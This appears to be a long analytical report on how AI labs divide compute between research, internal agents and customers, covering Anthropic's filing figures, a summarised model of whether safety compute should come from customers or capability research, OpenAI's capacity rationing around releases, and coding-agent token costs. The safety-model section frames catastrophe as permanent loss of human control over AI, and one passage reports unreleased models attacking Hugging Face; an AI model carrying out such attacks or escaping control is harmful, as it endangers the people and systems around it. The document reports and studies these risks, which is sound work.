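Anthropic brought in about $6.80 for each dollar it spent on serving customers in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware estimates that partner fees and marketing took 19 cents of each dollar of revenue, which lowers the return to about $5.50. If Anthropic had moved a tenth of its R&D compute, worth about $0.6 billion, to serving customers, its serving capacity would have grown by a quarter. At the average return of $6.80, that would have brought in about $4 billion more over the six months.

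In the earlier example, where a lab weighs research against customers, a jump in demand pulls chips out of research. Anthropic did the opposite, raising R&D's share from about half to two thirds. By the same formula, its split implies that it weighted research and customers about equally in early 2025. A year later, with revenue up fourteenfold, the split implies that it gave research about twice as much weight as customers.

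The simplest explanation is that Anthropic values research more than the sales it gives up. In the filing it calls itself "first and foremost a research lab", and Gan infers that it values using a unit of compute for research more than the revenue that unit would earn from customers. On thezvi's reading, the business plan centers on "closing the loop", or having AI systems improve their own successors, and Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals otherwise. A company that believed this would give up a lot of current revenue.

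This inference is circular, because it uses the split as evidence for the valuation that is supposed to explain the split. The expected share price doesn't help much either. Press reports put Anthropic's value at listing between $1.5 trillion and $2 trillion, so a tenth of its research would be worth more than $4 billion of sales if it added 0.3 percent to the company's value. But that listing value is more than 30 times annual revenue at the second-quarter pace, and investors would presumably have put a high multiple on the extra sales too.

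The next sale may also be worth much less than the average one. Subscribers pay a flat fee, so a higher usage cap uses more chips without adding revenue that month. Customers queue mostly at busy hours, and chips added for those hours earn less during the rest of the day. Some sales may even do harm. Anthropic estimates that 5 to 7 percent of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms of service, according to Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026), and these customers probably include rival labs that train their own models on Claude's answers.

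Price matters here as well. If a company has to cut its price to sell more, the revenue from one more unit is

price × (1 − 1/e),

where e is the price elasticity of demand, the percentage rise in use for each one percent fall in price. Gan cites short-run estimates for language models that put e just above one. At e = 1.1, the next unit brings in only 9 percent of its price, and the $6.80 shrinks to about 60 cents. Anthropic would then do better to leave the chips in research.

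That calculation would resolve the puzzle if Anthropic had to cut prices to find more buyers. Anthropic says it doesn't, because customers already want more than it can supply at current prices. Whether the split makes commercial sense therefore depends on whose demand is unmet. If it is mainly that of capped subscribers and free users, the next dollar spent on serving earns little and the split makes sense. If it is that of businesses that pay by the token, Anthropic is turning away sales that would earn close to the full return. Its statement about excess demand covers both groups, so it doesn't show which case applies.

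The difficulty of moving chips between uses may explain a week's shortage, but it is a poor explanation for a split that moved steadily towards research over a year. Anthropic runs Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPUs and chips from Nvidia and AMD, and taking chips out of a long training run is hard, as section one described. But this applies to chips already in place. Roughly three quarters of the compute bill in the first half of 2026 was growth since the year before, and Anthropic could decide where the new capacity went. It also tells investors that it treats all its compute as one pool.

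Research may also sustain existing sales. Customers who pay by the token can switch quickly to a competitor's model, so a lab that stopped releasing better models would gradually lose revenue. Anthropic had about $10.8 billion left from its first-half revenue after serving costs, partner fees and marketing, and it spent at least $5.9 billion on R&D compute. That compute paid for itself if, without it, Anthropic would eventually have lost margin equal to a little over half of the $10.8 billion. This condition is fairly easy to meet when rivals release new models every few months.

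Revenue growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026, and thezvi blames a run of Claude models that users liked less while OpenAI's improved. That would fit the argument from renewal, but thezvi also mentions claims that demand is seasonal, and Understanding AI suggests that demand for Claude Code and other products may be nearing saturation. Another gap is that the argument justifies a large research programme but can't show that the programme's last tenth is worth more than a 25% increase in serving capacity.

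The premium that Anthropic pays for short-term compute sets a lower bound on the value of the last unit. But even paying double the usual price would show only that the next dollar of ordinary compute is worth at least about $2, well below $6.80. The figures fit best if Anthropic places a high value on future models and its next sale is worth less than the average. How much each factor contributes depends on what customers at the cap would have paid.

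### Agents as a claim on the pool

Part of Anthropic's R&D spending goes to inference, because its staff and agents run Claude on the same chips as its customers do. In September 2026 Claude models wrote 90 percent of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase, according to Mint, and in the third quarter the average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. These are the company's own measures, and more code does not necessarily mean more progress, but Claude uses tokens for every line it writes.

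Anthropic reports having about 30,000 agents at work. Estimating how many chips they need would require knowing how many tokens each one uses and on which model. If 30,000 agents ran around the clock for six months, they would work about 131 million hours. At illustrative rates of $1 and $10 of compute an hour, that would cost $0.13 billion and $1.3 billion, or 1.5 percent and 15 percent of the half-year compute bill. At the higher rate, internal agents would use more than half as much compute as all of Anthropic's paying customers.

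Internal agents can also raise the demand for other R&D compute. A researcher who can write and launch many more experiments in a day will want more chips to run them. Whitfill and Wu asked how far research labour can replace compute, but when a model does the labour, adding more of it uses chips from the same pool.

This blurs the line between training and inference in the accounts. Running a coding agent for a customer counts towards cost of revenue, while running the same model on the same work for an Anthropic engineer counts as R&D. Total inference may therefore use much more than the third or so of compute that serves paying and free users. *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, the 2026 proposal described earlier, would show this division by tracking how a lab distributes its compute. The filing gives investors a total for all of Anthropic's compute and a cost for serving paying customers,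 but most of what the proposal would track falls within the difference between the two.

### Whether customers or research should pay for safety

A lab that wants to do more safety research has to take compute from other uses. OpenAI did not specify which uses in its 2023 pledge, and the team that expected the chips ended up competing with everyone else for them. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, works out whether the compute should come from serving customers or from capability research, the work that makes models more powerful.

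The model covers one lab during a "takeoff period", which runs from the first AI systems that can automate coding to systems better than the top human experts. A regulator wants to minimize the probability of a catastrophe, defined as permanent loss of human control over AI. The regulator may not reduce customers' service by more than a set amount or delay any milestone by more than 12 months. At full speed the period lasts 18 months and the probability of catastrophe is 75 percent. Both numbers are judgments that Gan takes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to see what follows from them. Compute doubles every six months. Safety research builds up knowledge that lowers all later risk. Half of the learning at safety's starting share of compute needs no dedicated compute, and the other half grows with the square root of safety's share.

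Customers start with 45 percent of the compute, and the value they get from it is proportional to the square root of their share. In the main case, the regulator lets them lose 11.5 percent of the service they would otherwise have had during the period. Their share i can then fall until √(i/0.45) = 0.885, which gives i = 0.352. Moving the freed compute to safety raises safety's share from 5 to 14.8 percent without delaying any capability. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to about 58 percent, or to 51 percent if the lab uses most of the safety compute early, when more risk remains for the resulting knowledge to reduce.

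Taking the compute from capability research slows the frontier. Halving research's share would stretch the 18 months to about 22. Each point of safety compute taken from research then cuts 25 percent more risk than a point taken from customers, because safety knowledge has longer to accumulate before each dangerous level arrives. However, customers wait longer for better models and for the end of the period, when capability research stops and its chips become free.

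The choice therefore depends on how much of the freed compute customers can use. If their share is i before completion and j after it, finishing raises the service they get by a proportion √(j/i) − 1. Gan finds that research is the better source of compute when this increase is below 34 percent, which with i = 0.352 means j is below 63.5 percent. If customers can use all the freed compute, j is 95 percent, finishing is valuable and the compute should come from customers. If the chips suit only training, j stays at 45 percent and research should give up compute too.

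Those results assume that research starts with half of the compute. When its share is larger, removing one percentage point causes less delay because that point is a smaller fraction of the share. The delay is 0.09 months at a 65 percent share, compared with 0.11 at 50 percent. Above a research share of 64 percent, it is better to take compute from capability research than from customers, however much customers can use. Gan points out that at least 73 percent of Anthropic's compute went to something other than paying customers in the first half of 2026, compared with at least 62 percent in 2025. On the 2026 accounts, then, the compute for more safety research should come from capability work and not from customers, who already face rationing.

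The accounts support that conclusion less firmly than the gap between 73 and 64 percent suggests. The 73 percent includes free users, and without them the lower estimate is 66 percent. It also includes safety research, which Anthropic estimated took about 6 percent of its research compute in one week of 2026. Removing that as well leaves a capability share between 62 and 69 percent, a range that extends below 64 percent. Excluding internal inference unrelated to research would lower the share further. Gan acknowledges that the true share could be below 64 percent.

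The answer also depends on how quickly extra service loses value to customers, a rate Gan assumed rather than estimated. If value follows the fourth root of service instead of the square root, the compute should come from research in every case. If it follows the three-quarter power, the compute should come from customer service even when customers can't use the freed chips. The elasticity estimates that bear on Anthropic's split are just above one, which would imply a curve that flattens even faster than the fourth root and so favours taking compute from research. These are short-run estimates, and customers may respond more over a longer period.

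The model leaves out much that matters to an actual lab. It measures service by an index and contains no prices, so it can't be used to work out who would bear the financial cost. It represents rivals by a fixed deadline, and its stock of compute grows at the same rate whatever the regulator does. Gan also assumes that a regulator can distinguish safety research from capability research, although some work serves both. Anthropic says in the filing that it has already delayed releases so that safety measures could keep up, which means accepting slower progress for the sake of safety.

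Applying the rule would require better records than the labs now keep. Anthropic's 6 percent figure is based on best-effort labels for a single week's work, and with the 2026 accounts, an error of two or three percentage points in the research share could change the recommendation.

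## OpenAI's releases of 2025 and 2026 and the use that followed them

Anthropic's accounts give totals for quarters and half-years, which are too coarse to show how a new model affects the use of a lab's chips in its first days. OpenAI's record is more detailed because Sam Altman and his managers posted on X about capacity shortages as they happened. Their posts follow three releases: image generation in ChatGPT in March 2025, GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Claims of overwhelming demand are also good publicity, so the limits that OpenAI put on its own customers are better evidence than those claims.

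### Image generation

OpenAI added a new image generator to ChatGPT in late March 2025, and users filled social media with pictures in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli. On 27 March Altman wrote that "our GPUs are melting", referring to the chips that run the models. He announced temporary limits while OpenAI made the feature more efficient, but Nolan (2025) noted in *Sam Altman says ChatGPT’s viral image-generation AI is ‘melting’ OpenAI’s GPUs* that he did not say what the limits were. People on the free plan had to wait and were promised three images a day, according to TechRadar's *‘Our GPUs are melting’* (2025).

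Sign-ups kept rising. Altman said that a million people joined in one hour on Monday 31 March (Morris, 2025). ChatGPT had taken five days to reach its first million users in 2022. The next day Altman announced that the generator was open to everyone on the free plan. He also told users to expect delayed releases, which he did not name, as well as breakages and sometimes slow service "as we deal with capacity challenges" (NE Herald, 2025).

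Compute was a binding limit that week, because OpenAI put off launches it would otherwise have made. It could have eased the shortage by keeping free users out for longer, but it let them in after a few days, so it presumably valued serving them more than the launches it postponed.

Two of the four factors of inference demand, the number of users and the tasks per user, clearly rose, the second because existing users came back to make pictures. A picture probably also takes more tokens than a short written reply. OpenAI tried to lower two of the factors by capping tasks per user and having its engineers work to reduce the compute each image needed.

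### GPT-5 and the spread of reasoning

OpenAI was already growing fast when it released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users and that the company's revenue was running at $12 billion a year, double the January rate. A day after the release, Altman wrote that traffic on the API, the service through which other companies' software uses OpenAI's models, had about doubled in 24 hours, according to 9to5Mac (2025).

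The release also spread the use of reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer. Before GPT-5, ChatGPT users mostly had to pick such a model from a menu. With GPT-5, software that Altman called the autoswitcher sent each question to either a quick model or a reasoning model. The autoswitcher broke on launch day, and Altman said that GPT-5 "seemed way dumber" as a result. In a post that Willison (2025) quotes, he promised to adjust how the software chose between models and to make it easier to turn reasoning on by hand. He also promised to double the GPT-5 limits for subscribers to Plus, the $20 plan.

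On 10 August Altman said that the share of users who used a reasoning model on a given day had risen from under 1 percent to 7 percent on the free plan, and from 7 to 24 percent on Plus. He raised the reasoning limits for Plus the same day and said that the limits on every class of model would soon be higher than before GPT-5. The increase in limits was explicitly temporary, according to Dataconomy (2025).

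A reasoning answer costs more because the working consists of tokens too. If a plain answer takes 500 tokens and the reasoning adds 4,500, the answer takes ten times as much computing to write, even if the user sees the same 500 tokens at the end. The effect on the whole service depends on how many people use it. If a share q of users reason on a given day, and each of them uses c times as much compute as other users, average compute per user is

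1 + q(c − 1).

OpenAI has not published c. If c is 5, the rise from 7 to 24 percent on Plus raises average compute per subscriber from 1.28 to 1.96, an increase of 53 percent even with no new subscribers. On the free plan, the rise to 7 percent raises the average by about 23 percent.

Not all of this was customer demand. Free users had hardly used reasoning models before, and most of those who started probably did so because OpenAI's software chose one for them. OpenAI could have used fewer chips by setting the autoswitcher to choose reasoning models less often. The higher limits on Plus are better evidence that people wanted more, since a cap only affects people who would otherwise exceed it.

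Altman then published the order in which OpenAI would hand out compute, which The Stack reproduces:

1. Paying ChatGPT users, who would get more total use than before GPT-5.
2. API demand, up to the capacity already set aside and promised to customers, which left room for about 30 percent growth.
3. Free ChatGPT users, who would get better quality.
4. New API demand beyond that.

Room for 30 percent growth was not much on a service whose traffic had just doubled in a day. The last two places on the list are surprising, because OpenAI put free users, who pay nothing, ahead of new API customers, who pay for every token. Swapping them would have brought in more revenue that month. OpenAI's order makes sense if it expected free users to subscribe later, or feared losing them to a rival for good. The list leaves out research, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI took chips from experiments for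 GPT-5.

Altman added that OpenAI would roughly double its compute over the next five months. Its fleet grew from 0.6 to 1.9 gigawatts over 2025, so if it doubled between August and December, it had about 0.95 gigawatts when GPT-5 came out. That is plausible, though it would mean most of the year's new capacity arrived after the release that required it.

GPT-4.5, an older and very large model, used so much compute per token that Altman kept it for Pro, the most expensive plan, because "it costs a lot of GPUs", according to BGR's *ChatGPT Plus Users Get Access To More Legacy Models*. GPT-5 mainly increased tokens per task, through reasoning, and total use of the API. Altman's posts do not show whether the API growth came from new customers or from existing ones sending more work.

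### GPT-6 Astra: limits for security and limits for capacity

OpenAI restricted its next major release for both capacity and security reasons. Enough chips would remove only the capacity limit.

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to selected organisations and said that its paid ChatGPT plans and the API would follow within days. These organisations belonged to Daybreak Access, a programme for cybersecurity work, according to Axios' *Welcome to the AGI era* (2026). OpenAI had classed Astra as its first model to reach a critical level of hacking ability, and it restricts the strongest cyber functions to a small group of trusted defenders. Newsbricks' *GPT-6 Astra Delayed as Jensen Huang Declares AGI Has arrived* reports that OpenAI delayed the launch by several weeks to rebuild safety tools after other, unreleased models had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Altman told Bloomberg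 that there would be "different tiers of cyber access", according to a machine transcript in Owen's *OpenAI Is Now Rationing Capability by Tier* (2026). More computing power would not have prevented the delay or the access limits.

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6 Astra to paying subscribers in stages, but IT之家's *GPT-6 Astra需求空前，OpenAI称必要时会暂停Pro新增订阅* (2026) reports that a shortage of capacity also kept some of them from the model at launch. OpenAI reset their usage quotas for every day they went without it, and Altman called the launch a mess.

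A week later, on 10 September, Thibault Sottiaux, who runs ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex, announced that OpenAI would stop selling new subscriptions to the $200 Pro plan. He said these "put the most strain on our systems", in a post reproduced in Punto Informatico's *Tutti voglio Astra, OpenAI ferma l'abbonamento da 200 dollari* (2026), and admitted that the company had underestimated Astra. OpenAI by then had about 9.5 times the compute it had in 2023, according to Osmonbekov's *OpenAI has paused its $200 ChatGPT sign-ups* (2026). Existing Pro customers could renew, and the $100 version of Pro, the cheaper plans and the API stayed on sale, according to Dagens PS's *OpenAI stoppar nya Pro-kunder efter GPT-6-rusningen*.

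Closing the $200 plan to new subscribers makes commercial sense. The plan gives 20 times the allowance of Plus for ten times the price, so a subscriber who uses all of it pays half as much per unit as on Plus. On the API, Astra costs $50 per million output tokens (Willison, 2026), so $200 buys four million, which a busy agent can use quickly. OpenAI turned away the customers who could use the most compute for the least money. It put existing customers first in both years, but in 2025 it put new API demand last, while in 2026 it left the API open and closed a subscription.

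Astra seems to have increased tasks per user and tokens per task more than the number of users. *OpenAI高管：Astra需求太猛，新的Pro订阅或被迫暂停* (许, 2026), an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, splits token demand into the number of agents, tasks per agent and tokens per task. It suggests that token demand could rise 300 percent with only 20 percent more agents, which would require the other two factors together to grow 3.3-fold. This hypothetical case leaves out compute per token, but a model that can finish longer jobs should raise demand in this way.

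The evidence on tokens per task is mixed. Users complained that Astra consumed more of their quota than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the same task. On a test of computer use, however, Astra finished tasks in about 40 simulated minutes, compared with 75 for Sol, which may mean it took fewer steps. OpenAI then cut the quota consumed by some kinds of use to between a quarter and a third of the earlier amount. Because OpenAI sets these rates itself, the change could reflect lower computing costs or only a more generous policy.

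### What the revenue figures can show

Bloomberg put OpenAI's annualised revenue at over $40 billion in August, before Astra's release, and Axios and Reuters put it at nearly $70 billion in late September. The larger figure was measured differently, so the gap between the two is not evidence of a huge jump in revenue around the release.

| Period | Annualised revenue | Who reported it, and on what basis |
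|---|---|---|
| Mid-August 2026 | Over $40bn | Bloomberg, from unnamed people |
| End of September | Nearly $70bn | Axios, from unnamed people; adds sales through cloud partners |
| End of September | About $50bn | Financial Times, from documents for investors; leaves partner sales out |
| End of November | About $50bn | The Wall Street Journal, from unnamed people |

Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI's annualized revenue was nearly $70 billion, up more than 70 percent since the start of July. Nine days later, Mills explained in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (2026) that the higher figure included the partners' share of some sales, which someone had added back so that investors could compare OpenAI with Anthropic. If a customer pays $100 for a model through a cloud provider, Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and the provider's cut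 as a cost, while OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales.

The August figure may have the same problem. The Financial Times traced it to the same attempt to match Anthropic's method, according to Asianet Newsable's *MSFT, ORCL, NVDA, QQQ In Focus*. A 70 percent rise to $70 billion implies a starting figure of about $41 billion in early July. If the August figure of "over $40 billion" used the same method, OpenAI had barely grown in six weeks, whereas the Bloomberg report in Financial Express' *OpenAI’s annualised revenue crosses $40 billion as AI growth accelerates* (2026) said growth was speeding up. Either "over $40 billion" was a loose minimum or the figures mix two methods. Growth calculated from $40 billion to $50 billion is therefore no more reliable than growth calculated from $40 billion to $70 billion.

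Quarterly revenue allows a rough check on how much growth came before Astra. OpenAI took in $10 billion from July to September, nearly 50 percent more than in the previous quarter, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). That is an average rate of $40 billion a year. If the annual rate grew 70 percent over the quarter, from about $29 billion to $50 billion, and rose in one straight line to 3 September and another from then to the end of the month, it must have been about $44 billion on 3 September for the quarter's revenue to total $10 billion. Some $15 billion of the $21 billion rise would then have come before anyone outside OpenAI's selected organisations could use the model. If the quarterly figure was really $9.5 billion, rounded up, the rate on 3 September would have been about $40 billion, and half the rise would still have come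 before that date.

This calculation is crude because it applies a growth rate from the $70 billion measure to the $50 billion one, and because run-rate revenue differs from booked revenue. OpenAI's version of run-rate revenue combines active subscriptions with a projection of recent usage, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), which carries the Wall Street Journal's report. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI declined to explain its method. Codex's growth supports the same conclusion, though. It had 8 million weekly users in July and about 20 million by the time of Astra's release.

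Revenue also understates how much Astra increased demand for compute. OpenAI refused new customers for its largest plan from 10 September, and revenue doesn't include the use that customers wanted beyond their caps.

### What evidence would isolate a release's effect

Several things besides new models changed for OpenAI in the summer of 2026. Bloomberg's report on the third quarter credited the company's recovery to new models, price cuts and agents. OpenAI also had a new advertising business, students returned in September, and customers were moving between labs. Freedom Bunker's *From Bad To Worse* (2026), a weak source that describes a Wall Street Journal chart, puts OpenAI's share of business spending relative to Anthropic's at about 20 percent in January and nearly 60 percent after GPT-6, before it fell back to the mid-30s. The data come from OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access,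 so they cover only part of the market.

Customers who switch labs need chips at the new lab and free them at the old one. A release can therefore leave OpenAI very short of compute while adding much less to demand across the industry. The caps alone don't show how much of the demand is new to the industry.

The faster use rises after a release, the easier it is to tell whether the release caused it. Price cuts and school terms do not bring in a million people in one hour, so the image generator almost certainly caused the sign-ups of 31 March 2025. The doubling of API traffic within a day of GPT-5's release is nearly as convincing, although some of the added traffic must have come from developers trying out the model. A rise over a whole quarter has too many possible causes to credit to a single model.

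The best evidence of how much a new model adds to demand would come from giving it to a random set of accounts and making the rest wait, with the same prices and limits for both groups. OpenAI could then compare how much each group's total use grew, including use of older models. Suppose accounts with the new model go from 100 units of compute to 180 in two weeks, while accounts without it go from 100 to 120 because of the season and the news coverage. The model's effect is then 60 units, whereas a before-and-after comparison would give 80. OpenAI would still need records from other labs to learn how many of the 60 units came from rivals.

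Astra's staged release came close to such an experiment, but OpenAI chose the first organisations for their security work, and they probably use models differently from everyone else. The two groups also shared the same chips, so if heavy use by the first slowed the service for the second, the comparison would exaggerate the effect. OpenAI could also compare tokens per question while GPT-5's autoswitcher was down on launch day with tokens per question after the repair. That would separate the effect of automatic reasoning from the effect of having a new model, though launch-day users are hardly typical. OpenAI has published neither comparison.

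### Did GPT-5 earn back its development cost?

The same problem affects any attempt to work out whether a model paid for itself. In *Can AI companies become profitable?*, Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) tried this for GPT-5 in January and revised their figures in March. They had financial data only for OpenAI as a whole, so they counted everything it sold between the releases of GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and GPT-5.2 on 11 December, including older models.

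| OpenAI, August to December 2025 | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Revenue | $6bn |
| Inference for paying and free users | $4bn |
| Gross profit | $2bn |
| Staff, marketing and administration, without R&D | $1.7bn |
| R&D in the four months before the release | $5bn |

On these figures OpenAI made a gross margin of about 30 percent (90 percent interval 25 to 45) and roughly broke even after other running costs. Including the fifth or so of its revenue that it owed Microsoft, it would have made a loss. The gross profit covered only about 40 percent of the $5 billion spent on R&D. At that pace GPT-5 would have needed more than ten months to earn back the R&D spending, but it was OpenAI's leading model for four months, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken it within three.

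The estimate of GPT-5's inference cost may be too low. Sevilla and colleagues started from a reported 33 percent margin for all of 2025, which implies $8.8 billion of inference costs, and assigned GPT-5's period a share in proportion to its revenue. But Altman's figures show that the use of reasoning rose sharply in August. If that raised compute faster than revenue, GPT-5 cost more to serve than they estimated, and the gross profit was smaller.

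The R&D figure could be too low, because Sevilla and colleagues counted only spending after OpenAI released its previous reasoning model, o3, in April 2025, which leaves out the earlier work that GPT-5 built on. It could also be too high, because some of the $5 billion went into knowledge that later models also use. Extending the count to GPT-5.2 and to February 2026 raises gross profit to about $4 billion and R&D to over $7 billion, so gross profit still does not cover R&D.

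Many customers would have kept paying OpenAI without GPT-5, so the model added only part of the revenue that followed its release. If revenue had stayed at July's $1 billion a month, OpenAI would have taken in about $4.2 billion over the same period. GPT-5 would then account for about $1.9 billion of revenue and, at a 30 percent margin, less than $0.6 billion of gross profit. Revenue had doubled in the seven months before the release, so some of that growth would probably have come anyway. But if OpenAI had stopped improving its models, customers might have left for Gemini or Claude, and the revenue from keeping them would be attributable to GPT-5. The estimate of $2 billion lies between these cases, and the company's accounts can't show which is closer to the truth.

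OpenAI's finances a year later gave no sign that its models had begun to earn enough to fund their successors. Its adjusted losses widened in the quarter when revenue reached $10 billion (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*), and Epoch AI's *Our latest work* put the growth of OpenAI's compute spending at about threefold a year.

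## Claude Code and the usage limits of 2026

OpenAI's image generator drew a million people in an hour, while Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, added to demand by giving developers a reason to keep a model working all day. It runs in the terminal, where it reads and edits files and runs tests. Anthropic launched it in February 2025 and by July was describing "unprecedented demand since launch", according to Neowin's *Claude Code gets throttled as Anthropic rolls out fresh usage caps* (2025).

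The fastest growth came after February 2026, when Anthropic put a new model, Opus 4.6, into Claude Code. Anthropic's run-rate revenue was $9 billion at the end of 2025, $14 billion in February and $30 billion in April, according to *AI Is Using So Much Energy That Computing Firepower Is Running Out*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times. Anthropic later reported first-quarter revenue equivalent to about $19 billion a year, which fits that rise.

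Only part of this growth can be due to Claude Code or Opus 4.6. Run-rate revenue covers everything Anthropic sells, and its rivals were growing too. Use of OpenAI's API rose from 6 billion tokens a minute in October to 15 billion in late March. Weekly tokens on the marketplace OpenRouter quadrupled between January and March, according to *The AI rush is hitting a bottleneck*, an Economist article in Hindustan Times. More likely, several labs' models became good enough at about the same time to finish long coding jobs with little supervision. Cognition, which makes the rival coding tool Windsurf, reports in *Introducing our new Windsurf pricing plans* (2026) that as models improved, the longest sessions grew to dozens of model calls.

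### Why a coding agent uses so many tokens

A language model has no memory between calls, so at each step of an agent's work the software sends it the whole session so far, including the instructions, the files it has opened, the output of every command and its own earlier replies. *TraceLab* (2026) recorded about 4,300 real sessions of Claude Code and Codex, from 43 developers over roughly eight months. In the median step, the model took in about 119,000 tokens of history, roughly the length of a novel, plus 875 new tokens, and wrote 214.

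Prompt caching makes this affordable. The provider stores the intermediate results from processing the history, so the model processes only the new text and the customer pays much less for the stored part. The same sessions average 84 steps each, based on totals from *TokTier* (2026). The table shows what an average session would cost at the rates OpenAI charges businesses for using GPT-6 Sol in Codex.

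| Average session | Tokens | Credits per million tokens | Credits |
|---|---|---|---|
| History read from the cache | 12.32 million | 5 | 61.6 |
| New input | 0.55 million | 50 | 27.4 |
| Output | 0.04 million | 250 | 11.0 |
| Total | 12.9 million | | 100 |

A chat that reads 500 tokens and writes 500 would cost 0.15 credits at the same rates. The coding session uses about 13,000 times as many tokens and costs about 670 times as much. Without the cache, the session would cost about 655 credits, about six and a half times as much as with it. OpenAI charges 1,250 credits per million output tokens for GPT-6 Astra in Codex and $50 for the same number on the API. That implies a credit is worth about 4 cents, so the session costs around $4.

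The developers in the trace used older models at different prices, but the proportions are similar. Cached history makes up 62 percent of the cost in the example, and *TokTier* found that it made up 59.5 percent of the cost of the developers' sessions. Forty-three developers are a small sample, and a few very long sessions probably raise the average. Windsurf's documentation, *Quota-Based Usage*, gives an example of a job that uses 200,000 tokens to rewrite a single function. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) cites measurements on eight leading models in which agents working on a standard set of real software bugs used roughly 1,000 times the tokens of a chat.

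In the same measurements, token use on one task varied up to thirtyfold between attempts. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) tested whether models could predict their own token use before starting, and concluded that this remains very hard. In the studies that *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) reviews, failed attempts cost more than successful ones, because agents reopened the same files and got stuck repeating steps. Neither the customer nor the lab can usually tell in advance whether a job will cost ten cents or several dollars.

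A cached token takes little compute to read but takes up memory on the chip. *CacheWise* (2026), which studied Claude Code users on open-source projects, describes long sessions competing for that memory. Providers therefore clear the cache when a session goes quiet. In the *TraceLab* data, the cached share of a step averaged 96 percent when less than a minute had passed since the previous step, and 17 percent after more than an hour, so the model usually has to process most of the session again after a break that long.

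### A fixed fee and a few very heavy users

A chatbot user has to read and type, which limits how much computing power they can use. An agent can work while its user sleeps, and one user can run several at once. When Anthropic announced weekly limits in July 2025, it said that one customer had "consumed tens of thousands in model usage on a $200 plan" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

On a fixed-price plan, one such customer can use up the fees of many others. Suppose 100 subscribers pay $200 a month each, 99 of them use $100 worth of tokens at list prices, and one uses $20,000 worth. The lab takes in $20,000 and serves $29,900 of use. To cover that use, it would have to charge everyone $299, and many of the lighter users would leave, which would raise the average use per subscriber. A cap of $1,000 would affect only the heaviest user and cut total use to $10,900. List prices include a profit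 margin, but even if the tokens cost the lab half the list price, serving the heaviest user would take the fees of 50 subscribers.

Capping the few heaviest users therefore makes business sense for any lab that sells agents at a flat fee, whether or not it is short of chips. Those users are only part of the problem, though. OpenAI estimates that Codex costs businesses about $100 to $200 per developer per month on average. That is five to ten times the $20 a month OpenAI charged from April 2026 for a standard ChatGPT Business seat, which includes a limited amount of Codex.

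### What each of Anthropic's measures did to demand

Claude subscribers already had an allowance that refilled every five hours, and in late August 2025 Anthropic added a weekly one, which it expected to affect fewer than 5 percent of them. Anthropic told customers by email that nonstop use was "impacting system capacity for all", according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic throttles Claude rate limits, devs call foul*. Most people on the $200 plan could expect 240 to 480 hours a week of Sonnet 4, the mid-sized model, and 24 to 40 hours of the larger Opus 4. A week has 168 hours, so only someone running more than one copy at a time could use up the Sonnet allowance. The Opus allowance was about one working week for a single copy. The weekly cap reduced total use by the heaviest users and pushed them towards the cheaper model, but it did not address peak demand during working hours.

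On 4 March 2026 Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort in Claude Code from high to medium, so that the model thought for less time before acting. This reduced tokens per task for most users, who left the setting alone. Anthropic said in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* that it made the change because long thinking could make the program appear frozen, and that the lower setting also helped subscribers get more out of their limits. Users complained that Claude Code had become less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April. Heim told Scientific American that Anthropic had also started to default to Sonnet, which lowers compute per token.

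From 13 to 28 March, Anthropic doubled the five-hour allowance outside the weekday peak, which it defined as 5 to 11 a.m. Pacific time, and did not count the extra use towards the weekly limit. The company's notice, *Claude March 2026 usage promotion* (2026), gives no reason for the offer, but it suggests that Anthropic had spare capacity outside the peak, since a lab short of chips all day would not give away tokens. The promotion also adds to total use unless subscribers move work out of the busy hours.

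On 26 March Anthropic took the opposite measure. Thariq Shihipar, who works there, announced that subscribers would go through their five-hour allowance faster during those same peak hours, "to manage growing demand for Claude" (MacRumors' *Claude Code Users Report Rapid Rate Limit Drain, Suspect Bug [Update]* (2026)). Weekly limits stayed the same, but about 7 percent of users would hit session limits they would not have hit before. He advised people with large background jobs to run them at other times. Agents suit this approach because an unattended job can start at midnight, while someone with a question for a chatbot usually wants the answer now. The measure moves demand to other hours and hardly reduces the week's total, so it helps when servers are full in the morning and partly idle at night, but would help little if they were full all the time.

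In early April, Anthropic stopped letting subscribers use their flat-fee allowance in outside tools such as OpenClaw, an open-source program that runs agents continuously. They could still use Claude there by paying per token, through the API or a new "extra usage" system, according to Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026). For these users, the price of an additional token rose from nothing to the full rate, and people who pay by the token drop jobs that aren't worth the price. Boris Cherny, who runs Claude Code, said that subscriptions "weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools" and that Anthropic was prioritizing customers who used its own products and API.

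Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw and now works at OpenAI, instead accused Anthropic of copying OpenClaw's popular features into its own product and then shutting OpenClaw out. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts off third-party tools like OpenClaw for Claude subscribers* (2026) reports that Cherny contributed code that helps OpenClaw use the cache better. His contribution is easier to explain if Anthropic was worried about compute than if it only wanted to destroy a competitor. But the rule could have both saved compute and hurt a rival, and Anthropic's own agent kept its flat fee.

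### Copilot, Codex and Windsurf

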